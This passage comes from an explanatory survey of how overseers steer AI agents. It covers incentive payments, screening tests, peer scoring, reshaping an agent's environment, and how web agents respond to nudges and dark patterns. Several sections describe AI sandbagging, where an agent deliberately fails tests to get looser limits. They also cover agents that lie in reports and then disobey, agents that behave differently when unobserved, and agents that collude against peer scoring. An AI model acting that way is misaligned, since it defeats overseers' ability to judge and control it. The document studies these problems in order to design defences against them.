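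Suppose all the hunters pick hare and the overseer wants one to switch. It could pay that hunter for picking stag when choosing alone, but it would then have to keep paying after everyone had switched. The only other time it could pay is when the hunter goes first and picks stag, and the next one picks hare. This happens only 1/n as often, so the payment has to exceed n/2. Whatever cap the overseer sets on a single payment, the required payment exceeds it in a game with enough hunters, even if they have no regret at all.

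The solution is to let the cap grow with T. If every agent follows the plan, each gets a small bonus. If any agent departs from it, the overseer pays a large sum to each agent that did not.

| What the overseer sees | Largest single payment | Average payment | Directness gap | Rounds needed to halve the limit on payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole strategies, or all actions in a one-move game | Fixed | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
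| Whole strategies, with the best target still to be computed | Fixed | T^(−1/6) | T^(−1/6) | 64 times as many |
| Only the moves made in a longer game | Grows as T^(1/8) | T^(−1/8) | T^(−1/4) | 256 times as many |

Steering worked better in simulations than these rates suggest. In a two-player version of the longer stag hunt, learners from three of four starting points ended up in the worse equilibrium when left alone, and small, vanishing payments moved them to the better one. Zhang, Farina and colleagues also tested larger games, including a simple form of poker, with agents that used CFR+, a standard no-regret algorithm. The theorem's payments were too extreme to be practical, so they capped them at a constant and adjusted the bonus to the gap they observed. In most games, the agents reached the target exactly, in a finite number of rounds, with a cap of at most eight times the largest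 payoff. This was a favourable test because the overseer knew every payoff and had computed the best equilibrium beforehand.

### Why mixed equilibria need advice

Suppose the hospital charges €2 per crossing and wants exactly one robot in the ward each day, with the two robots sharing the crossings equally. It can toss a coin each morning and privately tell one robot to cross and the other to go round. It also promises €5 to a robot that follows its advice on a day when the other does not.

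Following the advice is now each robot's dominant strategy. A robot told to cross earns €2 if the other goes round, and −€1 + €5 = €4 if the other enters too. Going round would earn it nothing. A robot told to go round earns nothing if the other crosses, but would lose €1 by entering. If the other also goes round, it earns €5 instead of the €2 it could earn by crossing. Both follow the advice, so the hospital pays nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that this works for every correlated equilibrium, meaning any pattern of private recommendations that each agent does best to follow if the others do. Mixed equilibria, in which agents choose at random and independently, are a special case.

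Payments alone can't always steer agents to the outcome the overseer wants. Zhang, Farina and colleagues describe a game in which two agents each earn 1 if their actions match and lose 1 if they don't. The overseer wants the mixed equilibrium, where each agent picks at random and they match half the time. Each agent is then indifferent between its actions, so it has no reason to keep the odds even. The agents can instead play an equilibrium of whatever game the payments create, choosing one without randomness if it exists. They then have no regret, but the overseer always gets too much matching or pays a substantial amount. Advice solves the problem because the overseer does the randomizing and can reward each agent for the single definite strategy of following the advice.

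### Finding out what agents want by paying them

Everything so far assumes that the overseer knows the agents' payoffs. An overseer who doesn't know them can try raising the payment for an action until the agent switches to it, but *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail when the agent is a no-regret learner. Such an agent responds to its whole history, so if it did unusually well in the past, it can ignore a new payment for a long time without building up regret.

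In each round of their method, the overseer lowers the payment on the actions the agent favours and raises it on the others, keeping the sum constant, until the payments cancel out the agent's preferences. If one action is worth 0.4 more to the agent than another, for example, its average payment ends up about 0.4 lower. The overseer learns only the differences between the agent's payoffs, not their absolute level, but the differences are enough for steering. Estimating payoffs to within ε takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², so ten times the precision takes 100 times as many rounds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this dependence on ε.

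The overseer can then use its estimates to steer the agents. Its payments no longer have to shrink to zero, because the aim is the best outcome after subtracting them. In the long run, the overseer gets as much as if it had known the payoffs from the start, and the shortfall shrinks as T^(−1/4).

That method requires the overseer to see how agents choose in every round of a one-move game. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, extend the idea to longer games in which the overseer sees only the moves. They give each test payment its own label, or context, and assume that agents start learning afresh under a new label. Earlier rounds then don't affect the test, so the overseer can search for the payment at which an agent switches. The overseer uses about T^(3/4) of the first T rounds to learn, or about 1,000 of the first 10,000, and the rest to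 steer with its latest estimates. The directness gap and the shortfall from the best equilibrium shrink at roughly T^(−1/4), and average payments at roughly T^(−1/8).

Yorulmaz and Başar simulated a stag hunt and a two-player poker game. In the stag hunt, the agents followed advice after only a few updates, but the advice took longer to improve. In poker, payments and both gaps fell over 50,000 rounds after an unsettled start.

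The assumption about labels is demanding because the theorem does not cover an agent that carries lessons over from one label to the next. Yorulmaz and Başar leave relaxing this assumption to future work. Their method also tests every combination of complete strategies, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

Payments cannot work when the agent has certain kinds of private information. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which an agent knows which of two situations it is in and the overseer doesn't. In the first situation, the overseer wants action A and must pay at least 7 more for A than for B. In the second, it wants B and must pay at least 1 more for B than for A. The overseer sees only the action, so no pair of payments can meet both requirements.

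### Do language models respond as the theorems assume?

Researchers have not settled whether language-model agents are no-regret learners. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, found that the average regret of the models they tested often shrank over time, both in changing environments and in repeated games. But they also found simple cases in which the regret of GPT-4, then a leading model, did not shrink this way, and they declined to say whether language models are no-regret learners. The software around a model may also affect its regret. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) examines how regret depends on how that software presents the game's history to the agent, for instance whether it includes other agents' actions or only the agent's own. If the software does matter, a steering guarantee would have to cover both it and the model.

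More recent evidence suggests that capable models respond to incentives they are told about. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, games in which each player does better by being selfish but all do better if everyone cooperates. In single games with no added mechanism, every model consistently made the selfish choice. Contracts that let players pay each other depending on their actions were among the most effective ways to restore cooperation. The models usually gave self-interest as at least part of their reason. However, these payments came from other players instead of an overseer, and the models could see the payoffs. An agent working on someone else's task may not notice a payment or have any use for it.

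*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that standard mechanism design breaks down for language models, partly because their preferences change with the prompt and partly because they reason poorly about what others might do. But its measurements suggest that prompts rarely reverse a model's preferences in well-designed mechanisms, and the models it measured, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are far behind current ones. An agent with a dominant strategy also doesn't have to predict what others will do, which reduces the second problem.

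Better reasoning could create a different problem. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, reasoning agents in endlessly repeated games eventually play close to an equilibrium. But in some equilibria of repeated games, agents can give up money now to earn more later. If the promised payments are too generous, two patient agents could take turns triggering them. The steering theorems don't cover such agents, because they would have regret by the usual measure.

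The agents also have to believe the promise. An overseer whose promises work perfectly never has to pay, so it builds no record of paying. The promised payments can also be large when the overseer sees only the agents' moves. With two agents and a million rounds, the method of Yorulmaz and Başar requires the overseer to promise about 90 times the largest payoff in the game. A hospital might not have that much money, and the agents might know that.

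### What payments guarantee

| | One-off promises | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents? | Agents that never choose a dominated strategy | Agents whose average regret, counting the payments, goes to zero |
| What does it ensure? | They choose the target outcome, and the overseer pays at most k, which is zero if the target is an equilibrium | The average payment and the distance from the target both go to zero |
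| For how long? | Every time they play, while the promise stands | On average over many rounds, with no limit on behaviour in any one round and no fixed limit on the total bill |
| On what assumptions? | The overseer knows the payoffs and sees the actions; the agents believe the promise, don't collude and don't break down | The overseer knows a limit on regret, and knows the payoffs or can learn them; it can credibly promise large sums if it sees only the moves |

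Neither guarantee covers what happens after the payments stop. Two hunters who have settled on hunting stag may keep doing so, because neither has a reason to switch alone. But robots that the hospital pays €8 a day to stay out of the ward can each gain €4 by going back in once the payments end.

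## Setting incentives when the agent's goals and abilities are unknown

With the steering methods above, an overseer learns an agent's payoffs by watching it play the same game many times. A company about to give a new purchasing agent access to its bank account has no such observations. It may not know what the agent wants or what it can do, and the agent may have reasons to hide both. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) works out what rules an overseer should set in this situation.

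### Abilities can be hidden but not faked

An agent's type is the combination of its preferences, the actions it can carry out and the information it has. The agent knows its type but the overseer doesn't. Before the agent starts work, the overseer receives a report of the type and sets the rules based on it. The report can be a test score, an interview, a proposed action or a record from a trial period.

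An agent that can handle purchases of up to €100 can fail a test on purpose and pass for one that can handle only €80, but an agent limited to €80 can't pass the €100 test. Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, and Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that language models do it when told that a high score will lead to restrictions. It can also arise without planning, because if developers retrain every model they catch misbehaving, the remaining models include those that misbehave only when unobserved.

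After the agent reports its type, the overseer applies a reward schedule r. An agent that reports type t̂ and takes action a in world state θ receives u(a, θ) + r(t̂, a, θ), where u represents the agent's own preferences. A reward of minus infinity represents a forbidden action, so the model covers both charges and permissions.

### Why honesty is not enough

The overseer could use any combination of questions, replies and rules. The revelation principle, a classic result that Bergemann and colleagues extend to this setting, makes the search for the best one manageable. The overseer can match the result of any combination by asking for the agent's type, recommending a plan, and choosing rewards that make it best for the agent to tell the truth and follow the plan.

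To see why, suppose that under some complicated rules each type of agent sends a particular message and then takes a particular action. The overseer can build a simpler mechanism that takes the agent's reported type, sends that type's message on the agent's behalf and recommends that type's action. An agent that gained by lying to the simpler mechanism would also have gained by sending the other type's message under the original rules, because an agent that can pass for another type can also send that type's messages.

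In an auction, bidders only report their bids, and the auctioneer decides the outcome. An AI agent reports and then acts, so it can lie in its report and then disobey its instructions. For example, a purchasing agent could deliberately fail a test of whether it can make large purchases, receive the loose rules meant for agents that can't, and then make a large purchase. Rewards that are only enough to deter lying by agents that would obey afterwards don't prevent this. The mechanism must make an honest report followed by obedience at least as good for the agent as any false report it can make followed by any action it can take.

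### What a wrong guess about bias costs

In most of the paper's examples, the human loses (a − θ)² when the agent takes action a and the right action is θ. The agent chooses a to minimise (a − θ − b)², where b is its bias. Only the agent will learn θ.

Suppose the right action is 5 and the agent has a bias of 2, so it picks 7. If the overseer charges it 4 per unit of action, the agent maximises −(a − 7)² − 4a and picks 5. For a bias of b, a charge of 2b per unit leads the agent to the right action even if the overseer doesn't know what that action is. But the overseer does need to know the bias, because a charge of 4 would move an unbiased agent from 5 to 3.

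| Charge per unit | Action if the bias is 2 | Action if there is no bias | Human's average loss if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

At even odds, charging 4 is no better than charging nothing. The best single charge is twice the average bias, and the remaining loss equals the variance of the bias.

Letting the agent choose its own charge doesn't help. Suppose the right action is 5 on average, and the overseer offers a choice between no charge and a charge of 4 per unit with a fixed refund. The biased agent accepts the charge only if the refund is at least 24, because it pays 20 and loses another 4 by ending up two units from where it wants to be. The unbiased agent accepts for a refund of 16, because it pays 12 and also loses 4. Any refund large enough to attract the biased agent therefore attracts the unbiased one too.

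### When a test can reveal bias

A test of ability can still help if an agent's ability is evidence of its bias. Suppose the right amount for a purchasing agent to spend is equally likely to be any amount from €0 to €100, and the agent overspends by the amount of its bias. The overseer sets a spending limit. Raising the limit helps when the right amount is above it, but hurts when the right amount is just below it and the agent spends up to the limit anyway. These effects balance at €100 minus the bias, so the best limit is that amount or the most the agent can handle, whichever is lower.

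| | Agent that can handle €80 | Agent that can handle €100 | Best limits when the overseer can't tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abler agent is less biased | Overspends by €30; ideal limit €70 | Overspends by €10; ideal limit €90 | €70 and €90, depending on the test |
| Abler agent is more biased | Overspends by €10; ideal limit €80 | Overspends by €50; ideal limit €50 | About €64 for both, if they are equally common |

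In the first case, the more capable agent has no reason to fail the test, because failing would cut its limit from €90 to €70. The weaker agent would like the higher limit but can't pass. The overseer does as well as if it knew everything about both agents.

In the second case, the abler agent would deliberately fail the test to get a limit of €80 instead of €50. To prevent this, the overseer must give it a limit at least as high as the weaker agent's, which is the opposite of what the overseer wants. The overseer therefore does best by ignoring the test and setting one limit for everyone. Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities. If bias rises with ability over part of the range and falls over the rest, the best policy sets a common limit for some agents and different limits for others.

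These results assume that the overseer already knows how bias varies with ability. An overseer that wrongly believes more capable agents are less biased will give the highest limits to the agents that most need low limits.

The common limit of €64 is €100 minus the square root of the average squared bias. That average equals the squared mean bias plus the variance, so uncertainty about bias affects the limit as much as bias itself. Bergemann and colleagues also show that reducing either one makes reducing the other more valuable. An overseer gives a better-aligned agent more freedom, so the overseer has more to gain from understanding how that agent will use it.

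### Asking a weaker agent

A second AI system might be able to infer the agent's bias, for instance from the agent's written reasoning, even if it couldn't do the agent's job. The overseer could let this monitor set the charge, but the monitor may be biased too. If the monitor's target is one unit higher than the human's, it will set a charge of only 2 per unit for the agent whose bias is 2, and that agent will pick 6.

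Bergemann and colleagues solve this by limiting the monitor to a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the agent might have. Each schedule also rewards two extreme actions far outside the normal range. If the monitor picks the schedule for the agent's true bias, the agent never gains by taking an extreme action. If the monitor understates the bias, the agent jumps to the high extreme whenever the right action is near the top of the range, and the monitor loses more than it could gain from understating it. The human therefore gets the right action without knowing the agent's bias or the monitor's, as long as the monitor's is within a known limit.

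This is clever but risky, because the extreme actions must really be available. A monitor that misjudges the bias by 1% of the normal range will cause an extreme action about 1% of the time.

### Scoring agents against each other

When no monitor can observe an agent's type, the overseer can use what other agents report. Suppose two hospital robots share a lift that is safe half the time. When it is safe, both robots' sensors read "clear". When it is faulty, one robot's sensor, chosen at random, reads "fault" and the other reads "clear". The hospital wants the robots to use the lift only when it is safe, but each robot always prefers to use it.

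A robot that reads "fault" assigns probability 1 to the other reading "clear", while a robot that reads "clear" assigns that a probability of two-thirds. The overseer treats each robot's report as a prediction of the other's report. The score is twice the probability that the prediction gave to the other's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of all the predicted probabilities.

| Robot's report | Score if the other reports "clear" | Score if the other reports "fault" |
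|---|---|---|
| "Clear" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Fault" | 1 | −1 |

If the other robot is honest, a robot that reads "clear" expects a score of 5/9 for reporting honestly and 1/3 for lying. A robot that reads "fault" expects 1 for reporting honestly and 7/9 for lying. The overseer lets the robots use the lift only if both report "clear". It then subtracts from each robot's score whatever that robot gains from using the lift.

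Bergemann and colleagues prove that with two or more agents, a scheme like this can implement any behaviour the agents are capable of. The theorem assumes that each type has different beliefs about the other agents, because the score can't separate two types that would make the same prediction. It also assumes that the overseer can give unlimited rewards at no cost. When agents' preferences differ, an agent can gain a benefit M by lying that the overseer can't subtract exactly, so the score must be large enough to outweigh it. If one type thinks another agent is 50% likely to report "clear" and a second type thinks 51%, the overseer has to multiply the score by 5,000 × M.

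That is feasible in training, where a reward is just a number. But changing an agent's training reward is direct correction. An overseer that can influence another firm's agent only through charges and payments needs real money, so it can expect much less from the theorem.

Peer scoring also makes honesty depend on what agents expect of each other. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) contrasts such schemes with those in which truth-telling is a dominant strategy. In the lift example, one robot could always report "fault" and the other always "clear". Neither would gain by changing its report, and they would never use the lift. Bergemann and colleagues prove only that honesty is an equilibrium and leave preventing collusion to future work.

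Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply a related method to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They reward a model's answer according to how much it helps a third model, the expert, predict another model's answer. If the expert's probability for the other model's answer rises from 20% to 60%, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. The overseer doesn't need to know anyone's beliefs, because the expert supplies the probabilities. Training with rewards from an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when it was deliberately trained to deceive. The basic theorem requires all the models to share the same prior beliefs, but Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium without this assumption if the pool of models is large and varied.

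### Making agents' rewards depend on each other

Coupled rewards use the difference between two agents' actions to cancel their biases. Suppose the right action is 5, but two agents with equal and opposite biases would pick 3 and 7. The overseer knows that the biases are opposite but not how large. In this case, the formula of Bergemann and colleagues reduces to a penalty for disagreement. If each agent's penalty is 4.5 times the squared difference between their actions, they pick 4.8 and 5.2. With a factor of 49.5, they pick 4.98 and 5.02.

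A fine on disagreement makes agents agree, but not necessarily on the right action. They agree on the right action here because their biases are equal and opposite. If one agent is unbiased and the other has a bias of 2, they choose 5.9 and 6.1 under the smaller fine. If both have a bias of 2, they both choose 7 and pay nothing. The general theorem allows for unequal biases, but the overseer must know a rule that determines one agent's bias from the other's. Bergemann and colleagues leave open what to do when no such rule exists.

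### Are rules enough without agents that care?

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules alone will always leave some value unrealised. In its example, two firms' agents build software together. A contract can require each agent to contribute, but it can't specify effort that nobody can observe.

Suppose two agents can each choose to work hard, which has an effort cost of 3 for that agent and a benefit of 2 for each of them. If both work hard, each gets a benefit of 4 and is better off by 1. But working hard lowers an agent's own payoff by 1, whatever the other does. Now suppose the agents are prosocial, meaning that each maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff. Working hard still lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 but raises the total by 1, so each agent will work hard if λ is above 1.

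The general argument concerns situations that call for different actions but that a contract can't distinguish. Huang and colleagues prove that self-interested agents then fall short of the best outcome under any set of rules the paper considers. However, the theorem assumes most of its conclusion. Its key condition is that, some of the time, no best outcome is an equilibrium under the rules, and a loss follows immediately. The theorem's importance therefore depends on how often this condition holds. Huang and colleagues concede that it fails when contracts can cover everything, or when the overseer can make unlimited payments that depend on the outcome. Peer scoring assumes unlimited rewards, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

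In Huang and colleagues' experiments with hidden effort, self-interested language models under enforced contracts achieved 39% of the possible welfare in a prisoner's dilemma. Models told to maximise the group's total achieved almost all of it, even without a contract, but this mostly shows that models follow such an instruction. They also warn that a single selfish agent can make cooperation among prosocial agents collapse.

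That weakness is close to the main argument against relying on moral instruction. Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that nobody in an open system can assume that every agent has received a moral instruction, or that the instruction will survive strong pressure to earn more. In a simulation where higher-earning models spread, the only model that sometimes cooperated without any mechanism died out. When the models could make contracts, selection favoured cooperation.

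Making an agent prosocial is a form of direct correction, which the owner of a platform can't apply to other firms' agents that meet there. The owner has to rely on rules instead, and should expect losses wherever those rules depend on something the owner can't observe.

### Are models' preferences stable enough?

The theory assumes that an agent chooses consistently enough to look as if it is pursuing a fixed goal. Bergemann and colleagues don't claim that AI systems have inner desires, and they expect commercial pressure to make the systems' behaviour more coherent over time.

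Some evidence suggests that language models have consistent preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found few such cycles, but it measured the choices models make before they reason, so it leaves open whether the preferences survive deliberation.

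Other studies found less consistency. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that a single ranking of moral principles could explain 60% of the sets of choices, and that none of the five models was consistent across all 12 sets. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term rewards. Changing the scenario shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points but barely affected others.

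In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven models on four tasks and found inconsistencies that random noise around a single ranking couldn't explain. A mixture of several rankings, each consistent in itself, often predicted the models' choices better. This would be a serious problem for screening if a model followed one ranking in the test and another at work, because even an honest test result would then be a poor guide to what the model will do.

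Stable preferences may also fail to motivate. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured seven models' preferences among outcomes such as saving certain lives or adopting certain policies. The rankings were coherent and predicted 94% of new choices. Zhou and Ackerman then told the models that a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better piece 77% of the time.

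The result covers writing quality, not the choice between actions that a charge is meant to affect, and Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models. Still, an overseer shouldn't assume that a model will work for something just because it states a preference for it. Testing whether the agent responds to the actual charge or limit, in the setting where it will work, would be safer. Bergemann and colleagues accept that preferences can depend on the prompt and suggest reading their results as conditional on the prompt. A new prompt could then mean a new type, and the overseer would have to test the agent again.

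### What the theory guarantees

| | Screening by ability | Peer scoring | Coupled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents? | An agent with stable preferences that can hide abilities but not fake them | Two or more agents whose types all have different beliefs about the others | Two agents with opposing biases, each of which determines the other |
| What does it ensure? | The full-knowledge result if abler agents are less biased; no gain over a single limit if they are more biased | Any behaviour the agents are capable of can be an equilibrium | Both actions come as close to the right one as the overseer likes |
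| For how long? | One report and the work that follows, under fixed rules | The same | One joint choice of actions |
| On what assumptions? | The overseer knows how bias varies with ability and can enforce the limit | Rewards are free and unlimited; the overseer knows what each type believes; the agents settle on honesty | Losses are quadratic; both agents know the right action; the overseer sees both actions and knows how the biases are related |

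A company that learns from a test that its agent is both able and biased will want to lower the time limit afterwards. An agent that expects this has a reason to fail the test deliberately, even under rules that would otherwise reward honesty. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the overseer commits to its rules in advance, and leave rules that change with the agent's behaviour to future work.

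## Changing the agent's physical or digital surroundings

An overseer can also change an agent's surroundings, which can affect even an agent that ignores rules and payments. A software agent's surroundings are web pages, interfaces and permissions.

*A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) looks for a limited change to the environment that makes the decision the overseer wants the best one for the agent. It writes the agent's decision as f(θ, e), where e is the environment and θ represents the agent's preferences and abilities. The overseer can alter part of e but often has to work out θ by experiment.

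Suppose a hospital wants a delivery robot to go around a ward instead of through it. Cutting through saves the robot two, four or six minutes, but the hospital doesn't know which. It first adds a three-minute delay at the ward door. If the robot still cuts through, it must be saving more than two minutes, so the hospital tries a delay of five minutes and then, if necessary, seven. Each delay that fails rules out at least one possibility, so the search must end. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any finite list of possibilities, a search like this gets the overseer as close as desired to the best result the permitted changes allow.

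The proof assumes that the overseer knows how the agent makes decisions, apart from θ, and that the agent doesn't anticipate further changes. An agent that looks ahead could exploit the search. If the hospital tried to attract the robot to the longer route by giving it priority at the lifts, the robot might keep crossing the ward until the hospital offered it more.

### The box and the rug

In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein turn this idea into a procedure for harms that an agent's designers overlooked. Their example is a robot that pushes a box across a room as fast as it can and dirties a rug on the way. The robot's model of the room includes the box and the goal but not the rug, so it doesn't know that it is doing any harm. The procedure has four steps:

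1. The robot plans its best route and shows the user some sample runs.
2. The user estimates the harm from these runs, and stops if it is tolerable.
3. Otherwise, the user scores each available change to the room, assuming that the robot keeps to its route, and picks the one with the highest score. If doing nothing scores highest, the user stops.
4. The robot replans in the changed room. If it can no longer finish its task within an agreed amount of extra time, called the slack, the user undoes the change and tries the next one. Otherwise they go back to step 2.

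If the user runs out of changes to try, the room goes back to whichever arrangement caused the least harm. The score of a change ω is

U(ω) = (N_before − N_after) − C(ω),

where N is the penalty for the harm and C is the cost of the change.

The following numbers are invented. The robot's route takes 20 seconds, and the user allows five more seconds. Dirt on the rug costs the user €5 a month, but the user would tolerate only €1.

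| Change | Predicted dirt per month | Cost per month | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | €5 | €0 | €0 | The starting point |
| Block the rug with chairs | €0 | €0.50 | €4.50 | The new route takes 30 seconds, so the user undoes the change |
| Cover the rug with a sheet | €0 | €1 | €4 | The robot keeps its route and the rug stays clean |
| Remove the rug | €0 | €3 | €2 | The user never needs to try this |

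The chairs score highest because the formula doesn't count the robot's time. Only the slack limits how much the robot's task can be delayed, and a user who allowed ten more seconds would have kept the chairs.

### How much the procedure can promise

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein define four properties that a change can have.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible | The agent can still finish within the slack, and the harm does not increase | A sheet over half the rug |
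| Proper | The change is admissible and brings the harm within the user's tolerance | A sheet over the whole rug |
| Policy-preserving | The agent behaves exactly as it did before | Sliding the rug off the robot's route |
| Robust | The harm is tolerable whichever route the agent takes within the slack | A sheet over the whole rug |

The procedure guarantees only that the result is admissible, which is a weak guarantee because leaving the room unchanged always satisfies it. The result may not be proper, because every available change may leave too much dirt or be more trouble than the dirt it prevents. Even admissibility is guaranteed only if the user knows the robot's exact policy. A user who has seen only a few runs may miss a route the robot rarely takes.

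A change is sure to preserve the policy if it affects only features that the robot's decisions don't depend on. This robot ignores rugs, so the user can slide the rug aside without changing the robot's route. But a software update could reroute the robot over the rug in its new position. The sheet would still work, because it keeps the box off the rug wherever the robot goes. Robustness is therefore the most valuable property when somebody else can update the agent.

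### Surveys and simulations

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein surveyed people about a household robot that splashes the walls and a self-driving car that gives a rough ride, and analysed 180 responses for each. About 77% would tolerate the robot's splashing. 74% would put up a protective sheet, and 64% of those would pay $10 for it. For the car, 88% would tolerate bumps from driving fast through potholes and 57% would tolerate hard braking. 93% would install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed, and 62% of those would pay $50 for it. The sensor is closer to direct correction because it restricts the car's own driving, so the figures for the sheet are a better guide to people's willingness to shape an agent's environment. Both surveys recorded only what people said they would do.

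In a simulated room with a rug and a vase, the user could choose from 24 changes to the room. Five sample runs were enough to find one that prevented the harm without altering the robot's policy. Changing the room worked even when the robot had no way to avoid the harm, such as when a rug covered the whole floor. In a comparison method, the user approved or rejected the robot's individual actions. This feedback achieved almost nothing unless the robot could generalise, because the robot often replaced a rejected action with one that was just as bad.

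A second simulation had between 10 and 300 cars on roads with potholes. Filling a pothole carried a penalty of 2, and so did each car that drove fast through a shallow one, so filling a shallow pothole was worthwhile only if at least two cars would drive fast through it. Feedback sometimes worked as well as shaping when there were few cars, but it required someone to oversee each car individually. A filled pothole helps every car that passes, so shaping avoids the scaling problem that makes takeovers impractical for large fleets.

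In both simulations, a program played the user and was given every available change and the exact penalty for each harm. A real user would have to notice the harm and think of a change that would prevent it, such as the sheet. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein leave testing whether their procedure picks the changes people would make for future work.

The method is meant only for harms that are undesirable but not safety-critical. This restriction is essential because the procedure puts the agent's task first. If every remedy slowed the robot too much, the user would have to leave the harm in place. Accepting the harm may be reasonable when a robot dirties a rug, but not when it knocks patients over.

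*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) keeps a similar limit and compares shaping the surroundings with teaching the agent about the harm. Teaching works only if the agent can represent the harm and update its model, while shaping works only if the user can alter the surroundings and predict what the agent will do in them. The paper recommends shaping when the user controls the surroundings but doesn't know how well the agent can learn. A hospital whose robots belong to another firm is often in that position.

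### How interfaces steer software agents

A web page is easier to rearrange than a room, and its layout can strongly affect agents that use a screen. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested two nudges on 3,600 agents in a simulated grocery shop. A nudge changes how a page presents options without removing any of them. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each agent chose one product from each of six categories.

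| Page design | Chose the target product, no reasoning | Chose the target product, extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | About 50% | About 50% |
| Target already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Page says other shoppers preferred the target | 96% | 98% |

An overseer could use such nudges for good, for instance by preselecting an approved supplier on a purchasing page. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) shows that a default can improve an agent's choices. In the paper's game, players pick one of several baskets of prizes and can spend points to see what is inside. A recommended default raised the average score from 161 to 175 points for people and from 143 to 180 for GPT-4o mini, an older model.

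But the effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning but only 48% of the time with extended reasoning, so the default no longer had any effect. An overseer who relied on that default could lose all influence if the agent's owner turned on extended reasoning. The products were ordinary groceries, and a default might have much less effect on an agent with clear instructions about what to buy.

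### When somebody else designs the page

Anyone who can edit an agent's surroundings can influence what it does, including people who want to exploit it. Dark patterns are interface designs that trick users into doing something they didn't intend, such as paying for an extra that the site added to their basket without asking. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 web tasks containing dark patterns. On the 600 tasks built for the study, the patterns worked on agents between 60% and 79% of the time, compared with 31% for people. With the patterns removed, the agents completed nearly every task and never made the unwanted choice.

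Other tests give lower rates. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that agents facing a single dark pattern fell for it 41% of the time. *SusBench* (2025), which added dark patterns to 55 real consumer websites, found that people and agents both fell for preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, but resisted more obvious tricks.

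When Cuvin and colleagues compared four sizes of the same model, the success rate of dark patterns rose from 39% for the smallest to 74% for the largest. Part of this increase may reflect competence, because the smallest model completed only 12% of the tasks and may often have got lost before the trick could work. Longer reasoning also made some models more susceptible. In one test, a pop-up urged the agent to buy a particular air fryer before it sold out. With little reasoning, the agent dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different one. With much more reasoning, it closed the pop-up but later treated the message as a clue that the product was worth having, and bought it.

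Warning agents about dark patterns helps only partly. In *DECEPTICON*, dark patterns were 12% less effective on average when the agent's prompt described them, and 29% less effective when a second model pointed them out. Ersoy and colleagues gave agents step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular trick, which reduced their susceptibility by about 32%.

Human supervision has a mixed record too. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern. They asked 22 people to complete half the tasks themselves and to supervise recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent, doing the other half. People avoided ten of the patterns more often when supervising than when working alone. For example, 80% avoided a harmful default setting when supervising, compared with 33% when working alone. Everyone avoided four of the patterns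 in both conditions, and people fell for the remaining two more often when supervising.

These results are largely due to Operator itself. In an earlier test without supervisors, it avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Most of the supervisors' failures involved those five, so people often approved a step that the agent had given them a chance to refuse. For instance, only 25% avoided creating an unnecessary account, and 33% found information that the site had hidden. About 11 people saw each pattern in each condition, so these percentages are rough.

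Tang and colleagues attribute some of these failures to attentional tunnelling, in which supervisors look only at the part of the page the agent has selected. Supervision is therefore a poor defence against pages designed to hide things.

### Barriers and signals

A barrier, such as a locked door or a missing permission, limits what the agent can do, while a signal only gives it information that it can ignore. Signals include a corridor sign, a beacon that guides a robot swarm and a notice on a website. A preselected option also counts as a signal, because the agent can deselect it. A charge falls between a barrier and a signal, because the agent can go ahead despite it but has to pay.

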